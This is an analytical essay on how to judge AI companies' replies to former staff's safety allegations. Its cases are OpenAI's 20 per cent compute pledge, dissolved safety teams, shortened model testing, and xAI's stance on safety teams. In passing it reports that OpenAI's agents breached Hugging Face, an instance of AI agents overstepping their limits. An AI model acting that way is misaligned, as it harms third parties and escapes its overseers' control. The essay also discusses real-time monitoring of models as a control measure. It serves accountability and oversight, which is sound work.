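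The essay also contained more concrete claims, which Bot Mutiny relays from TechCrunch's report. Robinson wrote that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", or keeping nuclear reactors or the financial system from melting down. He said he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes, much less to actually make them". He argued that OpenAI's method of trial and error guarantees periodic failures. One of his examples was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he thinks it needs.

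OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making significant changes. He said it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. He also made two broader statements, which appear in the table.

| Robinson's claim | Closest words in the reply | If the claim is true, are those words false? |
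|---|---|---|
| He met no colleagues with safety experience from aviation, nuclear power or finance | None | No |
| Staff were too busy to consider big changes | "We're making significant changes" | No: he describes the past, and the changes listed are not to staffing or culture |
| Trial and error guarantees failures | Better monitoring, to detect concerning behaviour earlier | No: catching failures sooner is still trial and error |
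| OpenAI sprints from launch to launch | "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" | Partly: a company can sprint most of the time and sometimes stop |
| OpenAI is not taking the care that its systems need | It is making sure models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage" | Yes, on the natural reading |
| The culture is broken | None | No |

Robinson's claim about his colleagues' backgrounds was probably the easiest to answer. OpenAI could have named one person who had come from an airline or a nuclear plant, or said it was trying to hire such people, but Pusateri did neither. The outside evaluators may include people with that experience, but he didn't say so.

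Robinson and Pusateri contradict each other about how careful OpenAI is. Robinson thinks OpenAI is building systems it cannot yet handle safely, and Pusateri said it is making sure this doesn't happen. That is a denial, so it would be unfair to call his whole statement a non-denial denial. But the denial is soft, because OpenAI decides what counts as managing a model safely, and "making sure" can describe an effort that is still under way. His sentence about holding models back had some basis. OpenAI had just shelved a model that failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin notes, and had recently paused some of its training.

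### Trimmed statements and short deadlines

Readers saw different amounts of Pusateri's statement. Bot Mutiny quotes both of its long sentences. Constantin, drawing on Bloomberg's report, paraphrases most of the measures and the line about capability but omits the line about pausing. The News International reduces the statement to one sentence, in which OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

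By this test, the fuller text contains a denial but that one sentence does not. Someone who had read only the short version would blame OpenAI for leaving out a denial that the news outlet cut. It is worth looking for the longest published version before judging a reply, though even that may leave out part of what the company sent. If only a fragment is available, the safe wording is that the company did not address the claim in the statement the outlet quoted.

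Pusateri may also have had only a few hours to reply, because TechCrunch reported on Robinson's essay the day it came out. Answering the point about aviation and nuclear experience with confidence would have meant searching thousands of employees' CVs. A press office short of time will use what it already has, usually a list of current projects. Lack of time excuses an incomplete first reply, but it hardly excuses never returning to the subject. Altman and Brockman gave a longer answer to Leike within a day.

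### The same test for the accuser

A reader can also reverse the test by assuming that the company's account is right and asking which sentences of the allegation would then be false. Nothing OpenAI might produce could disprove "The culture is broken", and Robinson doesn't blame the people in that culture. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Pusateri could only have said that the culture was fine, which would have given readers no information, or talked about something else, so the lack of a denial here should not count against OpenAI.

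Robinson's sentence about his colleagues' backgrounds is more concrete, but OpenAI couldn't easily have disproved it either. If the company had named an engineer from aviation safety, Robinson could have replied truthfully that they had never met. Readers are likely to infer that OpenAI employs no such people, but he didn't write that. His sentence is still decent evidence, because someone who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches would probably have come across such specialists if they had played much part in those launches.

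Kokotajlo took a bigger risk of being proved wrong than Robinson did. If 25 of the 30 people had still been at OpenAI in August 2024, his figure would have been wrong, even with the word "about", and the company could have said so. OpenAI's failure to dispute his figure therefore deserves more attention than its failure to dispute Robinson's verdict on the culture, though how much more depends on what the company stood to lose by giving a specific answer.

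## Check whether the reply answers the claim that was made

Claim substitution can get past the test for denials, because the company does contradict something, just not what its former employee said.

In 2024, OpenAI gave a small, clear example of a reply that missed part of the question. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July with twelve questions about safety and the treatment of staff. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would give up any remaining means of punishing employees who spoke out, such as barring them from tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. That did not address tender offers, since an employee can keep every share and still have no way to sell any. OpenAI had little to gain by leaving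 this open, so it may just have reused a familiar answer.

The reply to the senators' first question, about OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute, is harder to judge. OpenAI and others changed the pledge's wording several times in 13 months.

### The pledge and its later wordings

A claim about resources usually has four parts: the total being divided, who receives the share, what the share is for, and the period it covers. To look for a substitution, a reader can list these parts for both the original claim and the reply and see which differ.

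Sutskever and Leike announced the pledge on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In May 2024, days after OpenAI broke up their team, Kahn reported that the team had never received the promised compute. The senators cited the announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote to their question. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered them on 31 July, and Altman posted about the pledge on X the next day, according to NDTV (2024).

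| Wording | Share of what | For whom | For what purpose | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | "The compute we've secured to date" | "Many teams", with the Superalignment team as the "chief basic research bet" | "Solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "The next four years" |
| Kahn's sources, May 2024 | The compute secured as of July 2023 | The Superalignment team | Controlling AI smarter than people | Four years, with no clear schedule |
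| The senators' question, 22 July 2024 | "Its computing resources" | Not stated | "Research on AI safety" | Not stated |
| Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | "The computing resources we had secured" | Efforts "across our company, not just to a specific team" | "AI safety" | "A multi-year period" |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | "The entire company" | "Safety efforts" | Not stated |

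No two rows match. The senators dropped the words "secured to date", the four years and the mention of superintelligence. Kwon restored most of the limit on which resources counted but kept the senators' broader description of what they were for. Altman began with "as we said last july" but then used wording that OpenAI had not used in July.

People often shorten things, so a change of wording is not always a substitution. The change matters when the allegation could be true under one wording and false under the other. Turning "four years" into "a multi-year period" makes the deadline vaguer but would rarely change anyone's verdict in 2024. Changes in the other three columns need more care.

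### Twenty per cent of what?

Leike explained in two interviews soon after the announcement that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI already had, plus everything it had on order. In episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more. Leike did not promise that. He said the team might need less than the 20 per cent or might have to ask for more.

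The pledge was a share of a fixed amount of computing power, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Altman's wording leaves out that limit, so The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported a pledge of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources. NDTV described Kwon's letter similarly, although Kwon had included the word "secured".

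This change makes the promise larger, whereas one would expect a company trying to avoid keeping it to make it smaller. It may even make the promise impossible to keep. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a press estimate from July 2024 of how OpenAI used a cluster of servers rented from Microsoft. The cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. A fifth of the whole cluster is 70,000 chips, but only 60,000 were left for everything else. A fifth of those 60,000 would be 12,000, or about 3.4 per cent of the cluster. The estimate came from one anonymous person and covers one cluster, and OpenAI may have had other chips for research. But it shows that the size of the promise depends heavily on whether the 20 per cent is a share of all computing or only of what remains after serving customers.

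Someone who accuses OpenAI of failing to spend 20 per cent of its current compute on safety is therefore holding it to a promise it did not make in 2023, though the mistake is partly excusable given Altman's post.

### A team or a problem?

Kwon wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". He makes two claims here, one about who was meant to receive the compute and one about what it was for, and each needs its own test.

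Kwon was right that OpenAI had not promised the compute to one team. The summary at the top of the announcement is ambiguous, because OpenAI wrote that it was starting a team and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

Leike read the pledge the same way at the time. In August 2023 Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested to him that the new team might have more compute per person than almost any other. Leike answered that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team that was good at running methods at large scale might end up using much of it. He said this nine months before he resigned, when there was no dispute his answer could influence, so it is good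 evidence for OpenAI. This reading also fits the size of his team, which he put at about 20 people.

Critics can also substitute one claim for another, usually by accident. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves the text of a Community Note, a correction written by users of X, on Altman's post. The note's author correctly objected that the pledge was for the superalignment effort and not for safety across the company, but then wrote that the team "never received the promised compute", as though OpenAI had promised all of it to the team. Tech Brew wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, which changes both the recipient and the total from which the fifth is calculated.

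The senators had not mentioned a team, so Kwon's remark makes more sense as a reply to Kahn's sources. Those sources had said that the team got far less than 20 per cent and that leaders refused its requests for more, and they concluded that OpenAI had not kept its word. Kwon disputed the conclusion by saying that the pledge was never to that team alone, but he did not dispute the factual claims. What he said about the pledge could still be true if the team had received nothing.

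### All safety work, or only superintelligence?

Kwon's account of the purpose is much harder to defend. In the announcement, OpenAI defined superintelligence alignment as ensuring that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent". It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms. Leike told Wiblin that preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and monitoring for abuse would continue separately, as part of work on the ChatGPT product.

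The two purposes differ greatly in size. Leike told Filan that the job of aligning OpenAI's current models had spread to many teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. If their compute counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it needed to do anyway to sell ChatGPT. The pledge would then require little extra research on systems that do not yet exist, even though OpenAI made it to support that research.

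The boundary is somewhat blurred, as OpenAI could point out. Leike hoped that his team's methods would help to align GPT-5, and OpenAI expected other teams to help in "scaling them up to deployment", so any fair count would include some work on products. Kwon may also have meant only that people anywhere in the company could use the compute for work on superintelligence. But he didn't write that, and "AI safety" usually means a much wider field. He wasn't short of time either, since he replied almost two weeks before the senators' deadline of 13 August.

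The words "always intended" are also a problem because outsiders can't check what executives privately meant in July 2023, only what OpenAI told the public and the people it was recruiting. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and Leike later told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who joined or stayed because of it had relied on the published wording, in which the compute was for superintelligence.

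### What the team reportedly received

Kahn's article relies on about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew how the Superalignment team worked. They said that the team's compute never came close to the 20 per cent, and that leaders routinely turned down its requests for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

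OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn, so the company's first public answer to the figures was Kwon's letter ten weeks later, in which he gave no figures of his own.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without its most influential advocate in arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed since the team began. That disagreement makes the reporting slightly more credible, since people repeating an agreed story would probably have given the same dates. It also suggests that office politics may explain some of the shortage.

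A New Yorker article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more precise figure in April 2026. thezvi reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". According to the article, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

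The reporters then wrote that researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, and added in brackets that OpenAI disputes this. Because the note follows the sentence about hardware, the published text shows that OpenAI denied reserving better hardware for profitable work, but not that it denied the figure of 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI may have told the reporters more than they printed.

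These two reports are strong evidence that the team got little compute, but they are less independent than they look, because The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's and all of them knew the team closely. They were better placed to know how much compute it received than how much other teams used on the same problem. If the chips were old, the team's share of OpenAI's processing power was also smaller than its share of the chips.

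### What the pledge required

The New Yorker's figure of 1 or 2 per cent is a share of the company's compute, apparently while the team existed. The 20 per cent OpenAI pledged was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly. OpenAI has not published the amounts needed to convert between them, but an example with assumed figures shows how much the difference matters.

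Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. Twenty per cent of that is 20 units. If OpenAI meant a single allotment of 20 units, spread evenly over four years, the work would get 5 units a year, or 5 per cent of the original capacity. Once capacity had doubled to 200 units a year, OpenAI could honestly say it was keeping a 20 per cent pledge while spending 2.5 per cent of its compute on the work.

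One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to count the pledged 20 per cent. The pledge might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The next table applies these readings, and Altman's broader wording, to a year in which capacity has doubled.

| Reading | Units due that year | Share of that year's 200 units | Would 1 to 2 per cent for the team break it? |
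|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of all current compute, for any safety work | 40 | 20 per cent | Unknown, because other safety work counts |
| 20 per cent of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 10 per cent | Yes, unless other teams added 8 or 9 percentage points |
| One allotment of 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 2.5 per cent | Only if other teams added less than 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| The same allotment, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 0.5 or 1 per cent | No |

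Doubling is a generous assumption, because the team lasted only about ten months. OpenAI's capacity would have had to reach 250 to 500 units in that time for 1 to 2 per cent of it to equal 5 units a year. The starting figure of 100 also includes chips on order, some of which were probably not yet running. If only 50 units were available in the first year, an even spread would have given the work 10 per cent of them. On realistic assumptions, the reported figure probably falls well short of an even spread, unless other teams were doing much superintelligence research.

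Kahn's sources also said that the team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute secured as of July 2023. That could be true even if OpenAI was on schedule, because an even spread would have made only about 4 of the 20 units due after ten months. It is strong evidence of a shortfall only if the pledge meant 20 per cent every year.

The refused requests are stronger evidence. Without them, OpenAI could reasonably have explained a low figure as a slow start, because Leike said in July 2023 that his team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to spend the compute wisely. But a team that keeps asking for chips has presumably found uses for them.

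Under the last reading in the table, no figure from the team's ten months can show that OpenAI broke the pledge. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the pledge by using most of the compute in the final months. Kwon could therefore have been right when he wrote in 2024 that OpenAI continued "to uphold this commitment", even if it had used almost none of the compute by then. But this is a weak defence, because OpenAI had already dissolved the team it called its chief research bet. And if Murati did say that the commitment was never realistic, OpenAI's leaders were probably not planning to use most of the compute in the final year.

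Leike offered OpenAI a better defence in 2023, in reply to one of Wiblin's listeners, who had asked whether 20 per cent of a fixed amount would look small as the company grew. Leike thought it was fairer to compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, and said that it was "a lot more" than a threefold increase. The shrinking percentage would matter less if OpenAI could show that it had achieved such an increase, but it has not published that figure either.

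thezvi calls the promise "massively broken". That is right if the compute was due every year and other teams did not make up the difference, and probably right if it was due in equal yearly parts. It is not proven on the most lenient reading, which OpenAI left open by never publishing a schedule. A careful reporter could write that several insiders say the team got a small fraction of what they understood OpenAI to have promised, and that OpenAI has not disputed their figures in public.

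### A different 20 per cent

OpenAI does not appear to have ever published a measured share of its compute for superintelligence alignment, or for safety as a whole. The closest figure is from August 2026. After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI announced closer monitoring of its models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reported how much compute the monitoring adds in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

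The number matches the one in the pledge, but it measures something different. An overhead is measured relative to the work it is added to. If monitoring adds 20 units to every 100, it uses 20 out of 120, or about 17 per cent of the combined total, and that share applies only to the work being monitored. Monitoring is also part of running today's models, whereas the pledge was for research on controlling much more capable ones.

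Monitoring would count as a safety effort under Altman's 2024 wording and could make up much of the 20 per cent, though most of it probably would not count under the 2023 wording. OpenAI did not present the monitoring overhead as fulfilling the pledge, but a reader who remembers only "20 per cent for safety" could easily assume that it does.

### The question that would have settled it

The U.S. senators made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number. In their letter, they asked whether it planned to honour the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research only if the answer was no. Kwon answered yes, so he did not have to give a percentage.

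A better question would have been: "How does OpenAI count the 20 per cent it pledged on 5 July 2023, and what fraction of that amount had it used by 30 June 2024 on aligning AI systems much smarter than people?" The senators could also have asked for the Superalignment team's share separately, and asked OpenAI to answer regardless of whether it thought it was keeping the pledge.

Including the date of the pledge makes clear which total the fraction is measured against, and describing the work excludes safety work on current products. Asking for the team's share separately lets OpenAI take credit for other teams' work without hiding how little computing power that team received. OpenAI could not easily refuse by saying that the size of its computing fleet is a trade secret, because the question asks for a fraction and not a number of chips.

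If OpenAI had meant a single allotment spread evenly over four years, the team would have received about 25 per cent of it after the first year. If total capacity was 100 units and the team received 1 or 2, it got 5 to 10 per cent of the 20 units promised. OpenAI could have shown that other teams accounted for the rest, or that it had planned from the start to spend most of the compute later. Either answer would have been specific enough for former employees to confirm or contradict.

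## Judge replies about dissolved teams and shortened testing

Kwon told the senators that the compute pledge covered safety work across the whole company. Companies give a similar answer when they close a safety team, saying that its work now happens throughout the company. When former staff say that testing was too short, companies tend to cite a procedure. These replies describe how a company organises safety work, but the allegation is usually about how much of it the company does. To judge such a reply, a reader needs to find out whether the structure or procedure guarantees any particular amount.

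### Where OpenAI's teams went

OpenAI dissolved three teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and put its safety staff under new management in July 2026. Some of its explanations for these changes make it easier than others to track what happened to the work.

After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, according to The Information. Schulman took over the top safety post, so there was a named person to ask until he left about three months later. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of the team's roughly 20 researchers kept working on controlling future systems.

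The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how OpenAI and the world should prepare for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The best account of where its work went is his farewell message, which a freelance journalist reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter. Brundage wrote that the economic researchers would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the others would join various teams. Some projects would go to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team.

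*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who was "excited to learn from" Brundage's work and said nothing about the team. This silence is less evasive than it looks, because Brundage had not accused OpenAI of denying the team resources. He wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much, and that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he also said he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety culture.

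Mission Alignment lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, OpenAI's spokesperson called the team a support function that had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and said the whole company now did this work. If so, OpenAI lost little technical safety research by closing the team, and critics who list it beside Superalignment overstate the loss. But Achiam had described the team's research as "wrapping up" rather than continuing elsewhere. Both statements can be true if the research ended and other staff kept explaining the mission.

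Some of the AGI Readiness projects therefore moved to another team in late 2024, only to lose that team about 16 months later. Achiam had also left by August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), so there is no obvious person left to ask what happened to those projects.

The change in July 2026 was easier to follow. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Mark Chen's memo put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, already the head of alignment, as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, The Next Web reported. Chen's reason, in the passage Wired quoted, was that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". This is the most informative of OpenAI's four explanations, though Chen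 was writing to staff, not answering a critic.

### Musk's answer to former xAI staff

In February 2026 two anonymous former xAI employees said the company did almost no safety work. One told Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said xAI had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. The other said that for a long time no human reviewed what engineers released to users. Field pointed out that the new organisation chart Musk had posted on X showed no safety team. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists the chart's four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents.

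The pseudonymous blogger Moth gives the fullest version of Musk's "everyone's job is safety" post on X in *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*. In this version, Musk says safety is "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He adds that Tesla and SpaceX have "no safety team" and make the safest car and the safest rocket. CryptoRank's *Everyone's job is safety* has the same phrases about everyone's job, fakery and outsiders, so those are probably Musk's own words. But in CryptoRank's version he says only that the two firms lack a "massive, independent safety department", which is a much weaker claim.

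Moth is also unreliable on dates. Moth's post says that three senior safety staff left in the same week as two co-founders in February, but *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that three people with matching responsibilities announced their exits in early December. Musk's own post is the better source for quoting his reply in full.

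In either version, Musk comes close to confirming that xAI lacks a safety team, and argues that such teams are useless. That is an open disagreement about how to run a company, and a reporter should describe it as one. He doesn't answer the more serious claim, that hardly anyone was checking the models. Even if "Everyone's job is safety" is xAI's sincere policy, it's possible that nobody had time to do the safety work.

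The available facts don't fully support either side. Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI's AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI. xAI was also recruiting for that team by early February, after Grok had produced a wave of sexualised images of real people. "Zero safety" was therefore an exaggeration, but xAI would have had little reason to recruit for a safety team if it thought safety departments were fake.

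Another weakness of the comparison with Tesla and SpaceX is that outsiders examine those firms' products whether or not the firms have safety departments. Regulators can force a carmaker to recall its cars, and a rocket company needs a government licence to launch, but xAI did not need such a licence to release Grok.

Devin Kim's lawsuit may test Musk's claim that safety is everyone's job at xAI better than the organisation chart does. Bloomberg reported that Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give its leaders. If Musk's claim is true, that presentation was part of Kim's job, but his account is still only an allegation.

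### The case for spreading the work out

A separate safety team often gets a nearly finished model. By then the company has chosen the training data and methods, and fixing a fault may mean repeating weeks of work just before a launch. A safety researcher who works with the people training the model can notice the fault early and change the training. Many safety techniques are also training techniques, so the researchers who invent them need the same code and chips as everyone else who trains models. Faster releases leave less time for a separate check at the end, so Chen's argument from speed is a serious one.

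Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of the company may have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Other employees can start to see safety as another department's problem, and the safety staff as people who say no.

A separate team isn't guaranteed resources, as the insiders' accounts of Superalignment's compute suggest. Some departments have no power, as Musk rudely pointed out, and closing one of those may lose very little.

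### The case against

Once a company has spread safety work across many teams, it no longer has a single safety budget to compare with last year's, a head of safety who can resign in protest, or a list of safety staff to count. Outsiders can then barely see cuts. Cuts can also happen without anyone deciding on them, because a researcher who joins a product team will have product deadlines and may spend a little less time on long-term problems each month.

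A merger also changes who settles disputes. If research and safety have separate heads, an argument about delaying a launch has to go to someone above both. A manager who runs both can settle it alone, and others may never hear about it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter post, makes this objection to OpenAI's July 2026 change, under which the safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer.

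Even employees may lose track of who is doing what. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. Dividing the work among more teams would probably make that worse.

A company can act on both arguments by putting its safety researchers beside the people who train models and also keeping a small group with the power to stop a release. OpenAI described roughly this arrangement in April 2025, when Obsolete asked about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's departure as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while a Safety Advisory Group under Sandhini Agarwal handled "all governance", including judgements about which safeguards a model needed. This is a far better reply than "everyone's job is safety"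 because it names a person and says what she decides. But OpenAI's published framework did not name the group's members, and the group's leadership was to rotate every year. Axios reports that Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026.

### Owner, headcount and power to delay

Three facts would show whether a company has integrated its safety work or just stopped doing some of it.

- **Owner:** Who is responsible for the work now, and how long has that person had the job? Responsibility for preparedness at OpenAI passed from Aleksander Mądry to Candela to Agarwal's group in under a year. Each was a real owner, but none of them had long to see anything through.
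- **Headcount:** How many people did the work before and after the change, counted in the same way? Suppose a company moves a team of 20 into other groups and a year later only eight still spend most of their time on the same problem. The company has lost 60 per cent of the effort without dismissing anyone.
- **Power to delay:** Can the owner hold back a launch, or only advise against it? An example of a delayed launch is worth more than a line in a policy.

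The table shows how much of this is public for each case. "None given" means the published replies and reports contain no answer, though the company may have one.

| Change | Explanation | Owner afterwards | Staff before and after | Power to delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Researchers joined the wider research division | Schulman, until August 2024 | About 20 before; none given after | None given |
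| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Brundage's message; the spokesperson quoted by Meyer did not mention the team | Chatterji for economics, Achiam for some projects | None given | None given; the team's role was to advise |
| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | The whole company now does this work | None given | Seven before, all moved to other teams | Probably never had any |
| Safety teams, July 2026 | Faster training calls for closer integration | Glaese, with Jain as interim head of safety systems | None given | None given in the memo, but OpenAI later shelved a model |
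| xAI, February 2026 | Everyone's job is safety | None given | Two or three for most of 2025; none given after | None given |

A few months after the July merger, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests, which is good evidence that such tests could still stop a launch. It doesn't show who made the decision, or whether Glaese could have made it if Altman had disagreed. Even so, xAI offered nothing comparable in its defence.

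Readers can use the same three facts to judge the accusers. "They disbanded the safety team" is true of all three teams OpenAI dissolved, but the accusation is much more serious if the staff stopped doing safety work than if they got a new manager. A former employee who knows how many colleagues stopped doing safety work should give the number.

### GPT-4o: squeezed or skirted?

Allegations about testing time should be easier to settle, since every test has a start and a finish. On 12 July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed the tests meant to stop GPT-4o, a new model, from causing catastrophic harm, because the company wanted to meet the May launch date it had set. Grassley (2024), a US senator's letter to Altman, summarises the article and says that employees described the safety procedures as "squeezed" and "skirted". Citing people familiar with the matter,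 Meyer later wrote that staff had nine days for the tests.

OpenAI replied that it did not cut corners, which usually means leaving out part of a procedure. It therefore denied skirting the procedure, but not squeezing it, which means doing all of it in less time than staff wanted. OpenAI could have squeezed its tests into nine days, completed every one, and truthfully said that it had cut no corners.

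The next step is to look at the procedure. OpenAI had introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so the framework was in force when staff tested GPT-4o. It counts in the company's favour that it had at least published rules beforehand. But a company can follow its rules exactly and still test too little if the rules set no minimum time or number of testers. The reply would have been much stronger if OpenAI had said that it met a specific minimum, or said how long the tests took.

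Nine days alone doesn't show that the testing was inadequate. The amount of work also depends on the number of testers, which neither the reported allegation nor the reply gives. Thirty people working for nine days put in 270 person-days, more than the 180 that three people put in over 60 days. Some tests also need calendar time regardless of staffing, because testers have to study the first results before they know what to try next.

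The launch date matters more than the number of days, because OpenAI could have moved it. In the same month as the launch, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was fine if safety work delayed releases. Grassley did not ask the obvious follow-up question, which is whether anyone on the safety team requested more time before GPT-4o came out and what answer they got. The three numbered questions in his letter are about confidentiality agreements, employees' requests to contact the authorities, and investigations by the financial regulator, so OpenAI could have answered them all without mentioning testing.

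### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automated tests. This reply deserves credit for giving a cause that could shorten the work, since software can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers overnight, while people might need weeks. It also implies that testing time had fallen, so the remaining dispute is whether the shorter tests were as good.

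Automation doesn't speed up everything. A biology expert trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model still has to think about what to ask next. Testers may also have to give a model extra training in a dangerous subject before they can test what a determined criminal could do with it. A reporter could therefore ask OpenAI which tests it had automated, which it still did by hand, and how many days it allowed for the manual ones. Automation explains the change well if the manual tests had as long as before, but only partly if they also lost most of their time.

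The allegation that testing was shortened also needs checking, by comparing testing times for similar models. Months of testing for a completely new model and days for a small update to a familiar one might both be reasonable.

About a week later, Obsolete asked OpenAI about the same story and got a weaker reply. The spokesperson referred the newsletter to the updated Preparedness Framework, said that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous", and suggested it was not "very fair" to say testing had been reduced. OpenAI had published the update around noon that day, shortly after Obsolete got in touch.

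A document published that day can't show what rules OpenAI followed when it ran the tests described by the Financial Times, because the old framework applied then. OpenAI could say that it had already adopted some of the new arrangements, since Agarwal had been leading the advisory group for two months, but Agarwal's role concerns who made decisions, and the newspaper's story was about how long the tests took. The reply as Obsolete reports it mentions no minimum testing time, and the spokesperson had good reason to quote one if the framework contained it.

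The update may even have supported the critics on one point. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see it but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Those tests are slow, and automation would not have replaced them. When a company answers a complaint about less testing with a revised procedure, comparing the old and new versions line by line can show whether the revision requires less.

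OpenAI answered a related question more precisely that week. It had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model." OpenAI had stated a rule and applied it to the case, so the newsletter Obsolete could check whether the company followed it. Obsolete found that OpenAI had released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing its safety report, even though OpenAI called the tool a frontier model in that report.

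## Decide what to make of work that outsiders cannot see

Obsolete could check OpenAI's rule about frontier models because the release dates were public. But companies often base their replies on things outsiders can't check, such as internal research, a confidential investigation or safeguards they won't describe. A company may really have 40 people on a project it can't discuss, so a reader who dismisses every such reply will sometimes be wrong.

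### Which facts need to stay secret

Companies have several good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Employers also shouldn't publish why they moved or disciplined someone, because that would violate the person's privacy. Researchers have reason to hold back unfinished work, since early results are often wrong.

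Each of these reasons justifies withholding some facts but not others. A reason applies only if revealing the disputed fact would cause the harm the company wants to prevent. For example, a company accused of shrinking a team can correct the numbers without explaining how the team's software works.

| What the company wants to protect | Why it may need to stay secret | What the company could usually still publish |
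|---|---|---|
| How a filter detects requests for help with weapons | Criminals could work round it | When the filter was running, and on how much of the traffic |
| A training method | Rivals could copy it | How many people work on it |
| Early research results | They may be wrong | When the project began, and who leads it |
| Why a researcher left a team | The researcher's privacy | How many people left, and how many replaced them |
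| The company's total compute | Rivals could infer its plans | The share that went to safety |

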